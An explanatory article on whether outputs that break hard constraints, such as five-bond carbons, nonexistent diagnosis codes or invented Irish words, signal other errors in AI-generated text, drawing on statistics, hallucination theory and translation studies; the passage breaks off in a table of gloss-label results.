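# Impossible outputs as a warning sign of unreliable AI generation

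## What is an impossible output, and what might it reveal?

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images, molecules or code after training on a large body of examples. Most of its mistakes take outside knowledge to find. For example, someone has to open the patient's record to learn whether a machine-written medical summary names the right drug. A smaller group of mistakes can be found from the output alone, because it breaks a rule that every correct output in its field must satisfy, whatever the facts of the case, and so cannot be right. Such a rule is a hard constraint, and an output (or part of one) that breaks it is a violation. Programs can spot many violations in a fraction of a second. It is much harder to settle whether a violation is also a warning about the rest of the output, which programs cannot check so easily.

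A model asked to invent an English word might offer "bneen". Gorman's *Theories of phonotactics* gives this as a stock example from linguistics: English speakers know that "blick" is a possible English word and "bneen" is not, even though the same sounds mean "delicious" in Maltese. A model might also propose a new drug in which one carbon atom has five bonds. Carbon has four electrons to share and forms four bonds in ordinary organic compounds. Chemists know a few exotic exceptions, such as the ion CH5+, but these are not used as drugs. Or a model might write a line of Python that adds the number 3 to a list of numbers. Python can add two numbers or two lists, but not a number and a list, so the program stops with an error when it reaches that line.

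Each of these impossible outputs has a counterpart that is possible but wrong. English has no word "blick", but it could have, and you would need a dictionary to check. A molecule with four bonds on every carbon may still be the wrong molecule for the disease. A program that adds two numbers when it should subtract them runs without an error. The constraints also depend on the system. For example, JavaScript, another programming language, accepts a list plus a number and joins the two as text.

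### How a model comes to write something impossible

A large language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Gutiérrez (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks*, gives the step as

p(next token | text so far) = softmax(W·h),

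where h is the list of numbers that represents the text so far and W is a table of weights fixed in training. The software picks a token from this distribution, appends it, and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is then a product over its T tokens, which Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write in essentially this form:

P(answer | prompt) = P(s₁ | prompt) × P(s₂ | prompt, s₁) × … × P(s_T | prompt, s₁ … s_T₋₁).

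No term in the product represents a rule of chemistry or grammar. Because the model was trained on many valid examples, it tends to give invalid continuations little probability, but softmax never outputs an exact zero. Gutiérrez concludes more generally that some probability always falls on outputs that violate the constraints. Common settings reduce this share by discarding the least likely tokens, whether or not those tokens are valid.

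Small chances of error add up over a long output. If each token had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking a rule, a text of 1,000 tokens would contain at least one violation about 63% of the time. Many rules also involve tokens that are far apart. For example, a fifth bond on a carbon atom is an error only because of the other four, some of which the model may have written much earlier. Software can block invalid tokens as the model writes, a technique known as constrained decoding, but this has to be added to the generation process.

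### Three kinds of constraint

Format constraints govern how symbols are arranged. JSON, a notation for passing data between programs, requires a closing brace for every opening one and quotation marks around every name. The checker, the program that decides whether an output satisfies a constraint, is a parser in this case. It needs only the notation's grammar, not any knowledge of what the data is about.

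Domain rules concern what the symbols stand for. They specify, for example, how many bonds an atom can form, which types of value an operation accepts, or which sounds can follow each other. A checker must first parse the output and then apply a model of the domain, such as a table of permitted bonds for each element and charge, or the type of every variable and function in the program.

A pattern can't show whether an item belongs to a closed list. A diagnosis code can have the right number of letters and digits and still not exist, and the name of a software package or library function can look valid in the same way. The checker needs a complete, up-to-date copy of the list.

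A written molecule can be impossible in either of the first two ways. Chemists often write molecules as lines of text in SMILES notation, where CC(C)(C)C is neopentane, a carbon atom with four others around it. *VALID-Mol* (2025) describes a checker with two layers. The first looks for illegal characters and unbalanced brackets, and the second builds the molecule and tests its chemistry. Adding another "(C)" to neopentane gives CC(C)(C)(C)C, which passes the first layer because its brackets balance but fails the second because its central carbon has five bonds, one too many.

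The order of the layers affects the statistics. *How to Make Large Language Models Generate 100% Valid Molecules?* (2025) sorts invalid strings into six classes by the error messages of RDKit, an open-source chemistry toolkit: bad syntax, unclosed rings, stray parentheses, duplicate bonds, errors of aromaticity (a property of certain rings) and too many bonds on an atom. If a string has several faults, the count includes only the first, so an unclosed ring can hide a carbon with too many bonds. Users can also switch off the chemical check. The blog post *sanitization and file parsing* (2025) shows that RDKit may then still calculate the number of bonds on each atom without testing whether the number makes chemical sense, so a molecule that loads has not necessarily passed the check.

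Sound patterns fit the idea of a hard constraint least well. Mayer, Kondur and Sundara (2025), in *The UCI Phonotactic Calculator*, note that speakers typically accept "blick", reject "bnzk", and put "bnick" somewhere in between. Every experiment that has looked for such gradation has found it. Their calculator also gives words graded scores. One version multiplies together the probability of each sound given the sound before it. It learns those probabilities from any word list the user supplies, so it is easy to set up for a new language. But no English word begins with "bn" or "bz", so a simple count of sound pairs cannot tell the two apart, even though speakers find "bz" worse. Anyone who wants a yes-or-no checker for words has to choose a cut-off score, and that choice determines how many words count as violations.

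### What a checker gets wrong

Let R be the set of right outputs for a task and A the set that the checker accepts. With a true hard constraint, R lies wholly inside A, so everything outside A is certainly wrong. Nguyen and colleagues explicitly assume this in their proofs, and note that the assumption fails when a constraint excludes the correct answer. If a right output falls outside A, the checker's rules are too narrow and the result is a false rejection. Outputs inside A are valid, but they can still be wrong.

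False rejections are not rare. *Generating Physically Consistent Molecules with Energy-Based Models* (2026) measured them in a field where models generate only the types and positions of atoms, and separate software infers the bonds. When the same checking procedure was run on reference molecules from a standard collection of drug-like compounds, all of them valid, only 88.2% passed. Most of the failures were atoms that appeared to have too many bonds, mainly in molecules with charged atoms. (A positively charged nitrogen atom properly forms four bonds, one more than a neutral one, so a procedure that misses the charge counts one bond too many.) By this measure, a generator that reproduced the reference set perfectly would still seem to break the rules in nearly one molecule out of eight.

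Some rules are partly convention. Chemists do not agree on what makes a ring aromatic, and RDKit's developers write in their manual that they had to "pick something arbitrary and stick to it". A checker built on a faulty rule may reject valid outputs as well as accept impossible ones. One proposed universal of language is that the sounds at the start of a syllable should grow louder towards the vowel. *An Evaluation of Universal Grammar and the Phonological Mind* objects that this rule forbids the English word "spark", because "s" is louder than "p", and permits "psark", which is impossible in English.

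Valid but wrong outputs are a more common problem than impossible ones, since most rules do little to test whether an output is true. Nguyen and colleagues had six small open models join the last letters of several names, then forced the final answers to obey constraints on format and admissible content. Accuracy ranged from about 60% to 90%, and a checker for those constraints would have accepted all the wrong answers.

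### The question at three levels

Suppose a model lists eight diagnosis codes in a hospital letter, and one of them does not exist. If the list of valid codes is complete and current, that code is wrong by definition, but we don't yet know how wrong. It may be one digit away from the right code, or it may correspond to nothing in the patient's record. Near misses certainly happen. On RDKit's mailing list, a user had built a molecule that he could draw and export but that the toolkit rejected. Paolo T. (2018), in *Problem getting valence*, replied that one carbon did have five bonds and that removing a single hydrogen would fix it.

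At the next level, an invented code might mean that the rest of the same output is less reliable. The other seven codes, or the drug doses further down the letter, might be more likely to be wrong than in a letter without an invented code. This would be so if violations and ordinary errors had a common cause, such as a rare disease about which the model had little training data, but not if the invented code was an unlucky draw from a distribution in which the right code was the most likely. To decide between these explanations, we have to compare how often the rest of such a letter is wrong with the base rate, which is the share of all outputs that are wrong, whatever a check shows.

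Then there are the model's other outputs: the letters it will write tomorrow, or its standing against a rival model that invents fewer codes.

An answer at one level does not necessarily hold at another. One model could produce more violations than another and be less accurate overall, even if its violations were unrelated to where its other errors fall. Conversely, violations could mark the hard cases very well for each of two models, but comparing their totals could be misleading because one developer had trained its model on the format of the codes and not on medicine.

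### A precedent in human work

Researchers also publish impossible results, and psychologists have nearly a decade of experience with one kind. *The GRIM Test* (Brown and Heathers, 2017) pointed out that an average of whole numbers can take only certain values. *Tools of the data detective* (Crone and Green, 2025) gives an example in which 25 people rate their mood from 1 to 7 and the article reports a mean of 6.98. The ratings must add up to a whole number, but a total of 174 gives a mean of 6.96 and a total of 175 gives 7.00, so no set of 25 ratings can produce 6.98.

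A mean M of N whole-number answers, rounded to two decimals, is possible only if some whole number is at least (M − 0.005) × N and less than (M + 0.005) × N. For the mood ratings, this range runs from 174.375 to 174.625 and contains no whole number. The test catches fewer errors as samples grow. With 25 answers, only 25 of the 100 possible two-decimal endings can occur, so the test has a three-in-four chance of catching a random error in the decimals. With 90 answers the chance is one in ten, and with 100 or more, practically every mean passes, whether or not it is correct.

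Brown and Heathers started from 260 recent articles in leading psychology journals and could test 71. Of these, 36 appeared to contain at least one impossible mean, and 16 contained several.

An impossible mean shows that the number or the article's description of it is wrong. A mean of 6.98 would be possible if each of the 25 people had answered two questions and the researchers had averaged all 50 ratings, with a total of 349. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) describes a dispute of this sort over experiments on whether men can smell women's sexual arousal. A critic treated each participant's score as a single rating and found several impossible means. The experimenters replied that each score combined two or three ratings, which would make some of the means possible. Ages in decimal years and missing answers can also make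 a correct mean look impossible.

An impossible mean shows less about the rest of the paper. Crone and Green judge that the usual cause is carelessness and only rarely fabrication, and they insist that an anomaly alone does not establish misconduct. Sometimes, though, an impossible mean does accompany more serious problems. In *Statistical heartburn*, van der Zee, Anaya and Brown (2017) examined four articles about diners at a pizza buffet, all from one Cornell University laboratory. One table gave means of 2.25 and 3.92 for groups of ten people, where the second decimal has to be zero. The same table's groups added up to 89 diners, while the text gave 95. The critics found about 150 inconsistencies and other problems in all, and journals eventually retracted 15 of the laboratory's studies. The case does not show how often an impossible mean accompanies other errors, because the critics picked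 these articles after a blog post by the senior author had made them suspicious.

*Sinomenine ameliorates rheumatoid arthritis in rodent models* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) pooled 38 animal studies of a plant compound. Eleven reported whole-number scores that the GRIM test could check, and seven of those appeared inconsistent. Removing the seven, one at a time or all together, did not materially change the pooled estimates, so the violations did not identify studies that were distorting the result. This is some reassurance about the average, but weak evidence that the seven studies were otherwise sound. The main arthritis score drew on 35 studies, enough to dilute the effect of a few bad ones. Removing the flagged studies would also change the estimate little if the remaining studies shared the same bias. Li and colleagues found strong signs of publication bias, and none of the 38 studies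 described how it had concealed which animals would get the drug.

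## How much can one violation say about the rest of an output?

Whether an invented diagnosis code casts doubt on the rest of a hospital letter depends on how error rates compare. Statisticians describe such comparisons with a few standard quantities that also apply to medical tests and smoke alarms.

The sensitivity of a check is the share of wrong outputs that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of right outputs that it flags. The likelihood ratio is sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate. Lift is the error rate among flagged outputs divided by the error rate among all outputs. A lift of 3 means that flagged outputs are wrong three times as often as outputs overall, and a lift of 1 means that they are wrong no more often than outputs overall, so the flag is uninformative.

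Take an invented example. A model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 200 are wrong. A check flags 15% of the wrong ones, which makes 30, and 2% of the right ones, which makes 16. Of the 46 flagged outputs, 30 are wrong, or 65%. The base rate is 20%, so the lift is about 3.3. The likelihood ratio is 15/2, or 7.5, and it converts the odds of an error before the check into the odds after it:

odds after a flag = odds before × likelihood ratio = (200/800) × 7.5 = 1.875,

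which is again a probability of 65%.

The other 954 outputs pass the check, and 170 of them are wrong. That is an error rate of 18%, only slightly below the 20% rate before the check. Passing is weak evidence of quality because the check misses 85% of the errors, but a flag can still be a good reason to look closer.

Lift depends heavily on the base rate. If the same check ran on a model that was wrong only 2% of the time, 13% of flagged outputs would be wrong, a lift of 6.6. If the model was wrong 60% of the time, 92% of flagged outputs would be wrong, a lift of 1.5. The likelihood ratio is 7.5 in all three cases, so it is the better number to apply in other settings, provided that sensitivity and the false-alarm rate stay the same. Estimates are also imprecise when violations are rare. With only 46 flagged outputs, a 95% confidence interval for the 65% figure is about 51% to 77%.

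Low sensitivity is realistic. In *Error Detection and Constraint Recovery in Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification without Prior Knowledge*, Kricheli, Vo and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers to give each picture a broad label, such as "tank", and a narrow one, such as "T-72". The T-72 is a tank, so labelling a picture both "T-72" and "self-propelled artillery" breaks a hard constraint. The labels contradicted each other on 126 of 1,621 pictures of military vehicles (7.8%), while the narrow label was wrong on 46%. Even if every contradiction involved a wrong narrow label, a check for contradictions would catch only 17% of those errors, and 41% of the pictures that passed would still have a wrong narrow label. On two collections of general photographs, contradictions occurred in 1.2% and 3.0% of pictures and wrong narrow labels in 14% and 42%, so sensitivity could be at most about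 8% and 7%.

### Leaving the violation out of the score

The check in the invented example could flag 16 right outputs either because it rejected some outputs by mistake or because "wrong" meant that something other than the violating item was wrong. If "right" instead means free of any error, a check for a true hard constraint that makes no false rejections has a false-alarm rate of zero and an infinite likelihood ratio by definition, whether or not the rest of the output is correct. Only scoring that leaves out the violating item can show whether a violation is a warning about the rest of the output.

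It is easy to confuse the error rate of a whole output with the error rate of the part outside the violation. Suppose that each letter lists eight codes and that 10% of codes are wrong. If a letter has one invented code, that code is certainly wrong. If the other seven are wrong at the usual 10% rate, the letter has 1.7 wrong codes on average, or 21% of the eight. The error rate seems to have doubled, although the other seven codes are no worse than usual. If letters are instead scored on whether they contain any error, every letter with an invented code fails.

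A fair test removes the violating item and scores only what remains. In some outputs, the violation is harder to separate from the rest. A program that stops at a type error, for example, produces no result to score. In such cases, researchers can repair the violation with the smallest change that works and then test the repaired output. Fixing other mistakes too would make the rest of the output look better than what the model generated.

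Differences in output length can also make violations and other errors seem linked when they are not. Suppose that half of a model's outputs have 5 items and half have 50, and that every item independently has a 2% chance of containing a violation and a 5% chance of containing some other error. Among outputs with a violation, 83% also contain another error, compared with 43% of those without. This difference arises only because longer outputs have more chances to contain both. The error rate per item is 5% in both groups, so a fair test should compare the share of remaining items that are wrong, or match outputs by length.

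How well a warning sign appears to predict errors also depends on how researchers grade the answers. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) examined scores meant to predict whether a model's answer is correct, and the automatic methods used to judge correctness. Both could depend on the length of the answer. If a warning sign and a grading method have the same bias, the warning sign will look more reliable than it is, while opposite biases will hide a real link.

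One way around this is to choose tasks with a single computable answer. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) does this for six kinds of long output, including matrix multiplication, code and translation. In a matrix product, a program can mark each number right or wrong without a human or another model as judge. Some errors are also violations in the sense used here. For example, an extra number that does not fit the dimensions of the matrix cannot be right, whatever the numbers are.

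### A common cause

Violations and other errors can occur together even if neither causes the other. Suppose a language model is "lost" on 10% of its inputs, perhaps because they concern a rare disease. When it is lost, it commits a violation 30% of the time and makes some other error 60% of the time. On all other inputs, the rates are 1% and 5%. Within each group, the two events are independent. For 100,000 inputs, these rates give the following counts.

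| | Lost | Not lost | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 10,000 | 90,000 | 100,000 |
| With a violation | 3,000 | 900 | 3,900 |
| … and another error | 1,800 (60%) | 45 (5%) | 1,845 (47%) |
| Without a violation | 7,000 | 89,100 | 96,100 |
| … but with another error | 4,200 (60%) | 4,455 (5%) | 8,655 (9%) |

Over all inputs, a violation raises the chance of another error from 9% to 47%. Within either of the first two columns, it does not change the chance of another error. A violation is informative only because it suggests which column the input belongs to. Of the 3,900 violations, 3,000 (77%) come from inputs on which the model is lost.

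The violation is therefore useful only to someone who cannot tell the hard inputs from the easy ones. A hospital that already sends every letter about a rare disease to a specialist would learn little more from an invented code in one of them. The violation also would not help much in choosing between two answers to the same question, since the input is equally hard for both.

The strength of the warning depends on the ratio between the two violation rates, not on their size. If better training cut the rates from 30% and 1% to 3% and 0.1%, an output with a violation would still have a 47% chance of containing another error, but the share of all such errors found in outputs with a violation would fall from 18% to under 2%. If training instead brought both rates to 1%, a violation would no longer be a warning, because outputs with and without one would contain other errors equally often, 10.5%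 of the time.

To test whether a violation indicates more than a difficult input, researchers can sample many answers to each input and compare those with and without a violation. Amit and colleagues draw a similar distinction for another warning sign, the model's confidence in each part of its answer. They measure how often a correct part receives higher confidence than an incorrect one, either across all answers or only within a single answer. A model can score well across all answers by being more confident on easy prompts than on hard ones, yet still fail to identify the incorrect parts of any one answer. In tests of more than 50 models, raw confidence often failed to separate correct from incorrect among the smallest units, such as single matrix entries, even where it worked better for whole lines.

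Different kinds of error may have different causes. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave a range of models 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words and used another model to find contradictions in the stories. Contradictions, like violations, can be detected from the output alone. Errors of factual detail, such as a character whose name changes, had a correlation of 0.304 with errors of characterization, such as a forgotten ability. Errors of style were almost unrelated to every other type. A correlation of 0.3 is modest, corresponding to about 9% of the variation, and the judging model may have consistently missed some kinds of contradiction.

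Length and difficulty also need separate treatment. In the stories, the number of errors grew roughly in line with story length, with a correlation of 0.48 for one model and 0.97 for another. Li, Guo and colleagues therefore counted errors per 10,000 words. Some prompts still produced more errors in every model, so the researchers also ranked the models separately on each prompt. A study of violations could make the same two adjustments.

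### Errors that produce more errors

A language model generates each token based on the ones before it, so a violation can also directly cause later errors. If this happens, violations and other errors will still be correlated among inputs of equal difficulty.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested for such an effect with a deliberately easy task. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of several common five-letter words. In every turn, the model received one or more words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but accuracy fell over later turns. To find out why, the researchers replaced the record of earlier turns with artificial records containing a chosen share of errors. Even with an error-free record, accuracy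 at turn 100 was below its starting level, so the length of the text explained part of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the record increased.

Larger models were no less prone to this, but models that reason at length before answering were not affected by earlier mistakes. Since such models are now standard for difficult work, this effect may matter less than it did. The planted errors were ordinary wrong totals, so the results show that one mistake can lead to others, but not that an impossible output is more likely to do so than a plausible wrong one.

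Amit and colleagues changed individual parts of long answers in a similar way and had the models continue from there. Errors in the earlier text led to later errors, which depended mostly on how much of the whole preceding answer was correct rather than on whether the nearest parts were. Accuracy also declined to a limited extent as the answer grew, regardless of earlier errors. This suggests that one violation in an otherwise sound answer does less harm than one among many mistakes.

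Repair experiments can mislead without a control. *From Architecture to Output* (2026) took 106 answers that each contained a false statement, replaced that statement with the correct fact, and had three models rewrite the remainder. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. Inserting a different false statement helped about as much, so the drop does not show that the original one caused many of the later errors. In a direct comparison of the two edits, 54.6% of answers were free of later errors after the correct fact and 60.8% after the new falsehood, a difference that chance could explain.

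One possible reason is that almost all of the original answers were wrong, and rewriting a bad answer often improves it, whatever the edit. A repair experiment on violations should therefore include one group in which the model rewrites the remainder with the violation still in place, and another in which the researchers replace the violation with a different one. The experiment would show that the repair itself helped only if repaired outputs improved more than those in both groups.

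Some studies find that errors spread little within an answer. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) marked each fact in an answer as supported or unsupported and tested whether errors tended to follow other errors. The correlation was close to zero even between neighbouring facts, and errors in the first sentence did not spread through the rest of the answer. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) found no systematic rise in false claims towards the end of longer texts, although it cites earlier work that did.

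These results are evidence against errors that build up, but they do not rule out a common cause. The calculation of whether errors follow errors is

r_k = Σ (x_t − x̄)(x_{t+k} − x̄) / Σ (x_t − x̄)²,

where x_t is the mark for fact number t, k is the distance between the two facts, and x̄ is the average mark in that same answer. Subtracting x̄ removes any difference between good answers and bad ones. If half the facts in one answer were wrong, in random order, and every other answer were nearly perfect, r_k would be about zero throughout. Yet a reader who found one error in the bad answer would have every reason to expect more.

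### Regular patterns and arbitrary facts

There is a theoretical reason to doubt that violations and factual errors are closely related. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares writing valid text with a simpler task called "Is-It-Valid", which is to classify a given text as valid or as an error. Half of the test texts are valid ones from the same source as the training data, and half are errors picked uniformly at random.

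Any language model can serve as a classifier for this test. Let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of errors, with |V| and |E| as their sizes. The classifier accepts a text if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E| and rejects it otherwise. The share of errors in what the model generates then has a lower limit:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, and err_iiv is the share of Is-It-Valid questions that the classifier gets wrong. The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, is the difference between the probability that the model gives to the texts above the threshold and the probability that its training source gives them. Ordinary next-token training tends to make δ small, because otherwise the model could fit the training data better by scaling those probabilities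 up or down.

The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. If the classifier accepts an error, the model gives that error a probability above the threshold of 1/|E|. The error counts for only 1/(2|E|) in the test, which explains the factor of 2. If the classifier rejects valid texts, the model gives them little probability. Unless the model is badly calibrated, the probability those texts should have had must go to other texts below the threshold. Valid texts below the threshold can have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|, so the rest must go to errors.

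An unrecorded birthday illustrates the limit. Suppose a model has to name a date with no information about the person, so it gives each of 365 days a probability of 1/365. One date is valid and 364 are errors, so the threshold is 1/364, just above the probability of every date. The classifier therefore rejects all of them, including the right one, and gets half of the test wrong. No text lies above the threshold, so δ is zero, and the formula gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%. The true rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

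Spelling is different because the same patterns recur throughout the training data. A model can learn them from some words and apply them to others, so err_iiv can be close to zero, and the formula then puts no lower limit on the error rate. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) illustrates the difference with pet photographs. A program can learn to tell cats from dogs in them, but no amount of training will let it work out a pet's birthday. By this account, spelling errors and unmatched parentheses disappear as models grow, while errors about rare facts remain.

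For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues also derive a limit from the training data. Let sr be the share of training examples whose question occurs exactly once with an answer, and N the number of examples. With at least 99% probability,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. If 20% of a billion examples about birthdays are one-offs, the second and third terms take off about half a percentage point each, and the model should be wrong at least 19% of the time, less δ. With a million examples the third term alone is nearly 12 points, and the guarantee is much weaker. These limits concern models fresh from their initial training. Later training can teach a model to admit that it does not know, which makes δ larger and the limit lower.

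In an earlier version of the argument, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) distinguish arbitrary facts from "systematic" ones, such as 572 < 120523, which follow from a rule. They see no statistical reason for a model to get systematic facts wrong. They also mention that older models, which predicted each word from the two before it, produced mostly gibberish, so false but plausible statements were never much of a problem. Modern models produce little gibberish but more plausible falsehoods, so the rates of rule-breaking and factual error evidently need not rise and fall together. The 2024 result needs more assumptions than the later one. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the 2024 lower limit becomes uninformative for a large enough body of training text, unless one also assumes that no unseen fact is much more probable than the others.

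This is a good argument that a check for violations will miss most factual errors, but a weaker one that a violation is uninformative when it occurs. The main analysis considers only plausible texts, on the grounds that the best models rarely produce nonsense. The theorem still holds if nonsense counts as an error, but the Is-It-Valid test then contains no nonsense, so the result does not show whether nonsense and plausible errors are related.

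A model that has learned a rule well should break it mainly on unfamiliar inputs. An earlier version of the work, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), lists inputs that differ from the training data among the causes of error. Such inputs are a plausible common cause of the kind in the table above.

The type of constraint probably matters too. Matching brackets is a regular pattern, but which diagnosis codes or software packages exist is largely arbitrary, so a model that invents a code has the same difficulty as one that invents a birthday. By this reasoning, a term that isn't on a closed list should be a better sign of other factual errors than a stray bracket, though the theory does not predict how much better.

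### What it takes for a flag to improve the results

A system can act on violations by discarding whatever the check flags. Shakarian, Simari and Bastian (2025), in *Probabilistic Foundations for Metacognition via Hybrid-AI*, work out when this helps a classifier. Their "error detection rules" withdraw a label if some condition holds, such as a contradiction with another label. Precision is the share of a classifier's uses of a label that are correct. Recall is the share of all cases that deserve the label and receive it. For a given label, the change in precision is

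new precision − old precision = [P(flag)/P(no flag)] × [P(wrong | flag) − P(wrong)],

where every probability refers to cases in which the classifier has assigned that label. Precision therefore improves exactly when flagged labels are wrong more often than the label is in general, which is to say when the lift is above 1. The formula requires no assumption that the condition and the errors are independent.

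The loss of recall is

P(right | flag) × P(flag) × old recall/old precision.

Withdrawing flagged labels can never raise recall, and it lowers recall unless every flagged label is wrong. Suppose each of the 1,000 outputs from the beginning of this section is one assigned label, so precision starts at 80%. By the first formula, precision rises by (0.046/0.954) × (0.652 − 0.200), or 2.2 percentage points. By the second, recall falls by 2% of its original value, because 16 of the 800 right outputs are withdrawn. The gain in precision is small, despite a lift of more than 3, because the check flags only 4.6% of outputs.

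A contradiction does not always satisfy the condition. In an example from Shakarian and colleagues, a classifier labels a picture of a car both "toyota" and "us", for an American make. At least one label is wrong, but the contradiction does not show which. If the classifier usually gets the maker right and the country wrong, a rule that withdraws "toyota" in such cases will remove mostly correct labels and lower precision. Shakarian and colleagues suggest that logical inconsistency detects errors for any kind of input. That is true of the pair of labels, but how likely each label is to be wrong depends on the data.

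Correcting a label is harder than withdrawing it. If the system replaces "toyota" with "dodge", and these replacements are right less often than the classifier's own "dodge" labels, the precision of "dodge" falls.

Rules need more information than contradictions alone to catch most errors. Kricheli and colleagues used an algorithm to learn detection rules from both contradictory labels and the predictions of several other classifiers. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity (the share of errors flagged) and the share of correct outputs not flagged. The rules reached 84% on the military vehicles, compared with 80% for a neural network trained to spot errors. Contradictions alone could have reached at most 59%, even with no false alarms.

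## Do invented words, codes and references break the rules?

In the experiment with pictures of military vehicles, contradictory labels could reveal at most about one error in six. A check might do better when a model invents an item, such as a word, a medical code or a reference to a scientific article. A complete list of the real items would expose every invention, but such lists can be expensive, and for some kinds of item none exists. Many checkers therefore test only whether an item has the right pattern. The share of inventions this test catches depends largely on how well the model has learned the pattern.

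### Scoring a word by its sounds

The phonotactics of a language are the patterns that determine which sounds can follow each other in its words. A program can apply them as a list of rules, which for English would contain the groups of consonants that can begin a syllable (such as "bl" and "str"), the vowels, and the groups of consonants that can end one (such as "mp"). The program accepts any word it can divide into syllables that fit these rules. It accepts "blick" but rejects "bneen", because "bn" is not on the list of beginnings.

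Such a list is short enough for a language model to write. In *Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs*, Taguchi and Sproat (2025) had models write small Python programs that produce words for invented languages, including one with Welsh-like sounds. The models then examined the results and improved the programs. A program that generates the permitted words contains the rules a checker would need.

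The alternative is an n-gram model, which learns from a word list. The calculator by Mayer and colleagues has a version that looks at one preceding sound, known as a bigram model; a trigram model looks at two. With made-up but plausible probabilities, a bigram model would score the two words like this:

blick: 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.12 × 0.08 × 0.30 = 0.0000144

bneen: 0.05 × 0.001 × 0.10 × 0.07 × 0.20 = 0.00000007

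The first number in each row is the probability that a word begins with "b", and the last is the probability that it ends after its final sound. "Bneen" scores about 200 times lower, mainly because "n" rarely follows "b". The probability of that pair is above zero because of words like "abnormal", in which the two sounds belong to different syllables. A trigram model would also take into account that the "b" is at the start of the word, and there would be no examples of that sequence. Developers usually give unseen combinations a small probability anyway, since otherwise a single one would rule out a word. They may also average the score over the length of the word, because every extra sound lowers the product.

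A dictionary lookup also catches invented words that sound right, but it rejects real words missing from the dictionary, including names, new technical terms and recent loanwords. Checks based on sound patterns can wrongly reject real words too, such as "vlog", which begins with a combination of sounds that English speakers previously met only in foreign names such as Vladimir.

These false rejections matter because invented words are rare. If a translation of 1,000 words contains 5 invented ones and the dictionary lacks 1% of the rest, the lookup will flag the 5 invented words and about 10 correct ones, so only about a third of the flagged words will be invented.

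### Invented words in Irish and Greek

Castilho, Fitzsimmons and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Fluency*, collected words that two OpenAI models made up while translating from English into Irish. In a pilot test, invented words had appeared in translations of scientific and medical texts but not of general news, so the researchers chose two articles and a talk, about wind turbines, computer processors and synthetic life. Counting only nouns and verbs, they found 21 invented words from the larger model, GPT-4.0, and 52 from the smaller GPT-4.0 Mini.

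The researchers then judged whether each word followed the Irish rules for spelling and word formation, which cover more than phonotactics. The larger model's inventions did in 15 of 21 cases, compared with 21 of 52 for the smaller model. A program that applied the rules as well as the researchers did would catch 60% of the smaller model's inventions but only 29% of the larger model's.

One of the convincing inventions was "gaothmhoill", for "windmill". It joins the Irish word for wind to "moill", which sounds like "mill" but means delay, and correctly changes the "m" to "mh" as Irish requires in a compound. "Aknowimid", for "you know", was among the least convincing. It is mostly English with an Irish verb ending, and it contains a "k", which is not in the traditional Irish alphabet.

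A ban on certain letters would reject some correct words, although it would be very easy to program. Castilho and colleagues count "evoláid", an attempt at "evolution", as a violation partly because the alphabet has no "v". But they correct another invented word, "cilivata", to "cileavata" (kilowatt), which also contains a "v".

A complete dictionary would catch all 73 invented words, but some of them are arguably acceptable. "Photomicrograph" had no official Irish translation, so GPT-4.0 combined existing elements into "fótamhicreagraf" and correctly changed the middle consonant, as a human translator might have done. Irish words also change at the beginning and end depending on grammar, so a lookup that recognised only basic forms would reject many correct words.

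In the pilot test, the models invented words where the text contained unfamiliar terms, which suggests a common cause. But Castilho and colleagues did not score the rest of the translations, so their counts do not show whether sentences with an invented word also contained more ordinary mistakes.

Results for Greek are more extreme. Chatzikyriakidis and Natsina (2026), in *LLMs Got Rhythm?*, gave three models 26 requests for short poems with a particular type of rhyme. The models' poems included invented words. One, "πυραφί" (fire-coloured), was apparently modelled on the real word "χρυσαφί" (gold-coloured), while others, such as "τσίγκλο", had no recognisable meaning. The researchers found that neither kind broke Greek sound rules, apart from English nonsense from some Llama models. They don't give a count of the invented words, so it is unclear how much evidence supports this finding.

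The same models were very bad at rhyme. Without help, Claude 3.7 met the request in one poem out of 26, and Claude 4.5 and GPT-4o met it in none. The requests were strict, and some poems failed because they rhymed on the wrong syllable or matched one consonant too many. Even so, a check on sound sequences would have passed practically all of the Greek poems, though almost none met the request. Greek sound sequences involve neighbouring sounds and recur in every Greek sentence in a model's training data. To rhyme, a model must compare the stress and sounds of two words on different lines, which Greek spelling often obscures.

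### Nonexistent labels in seven languages

Linguists who document a language often write a label under each meaningful part of a word. The English word "dogs" would get the labels "dog" and "plural". In *CWoMP*, Alper, Rice and colleagues (2026) tested an earlier model, GlossLM, which writes such labels one character at a time, so it can produce labels that do not exist. They counted every label that did not occur in the training data for the language. These made up 4.27% of the model's labels over all seven languages, but the rate varied greatly.

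| Language | Training sentences | Labels not in the training data | Correct labels | Correct labels among the rest (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gitksan | 31 | 44.8% | 10.1% | 18% |
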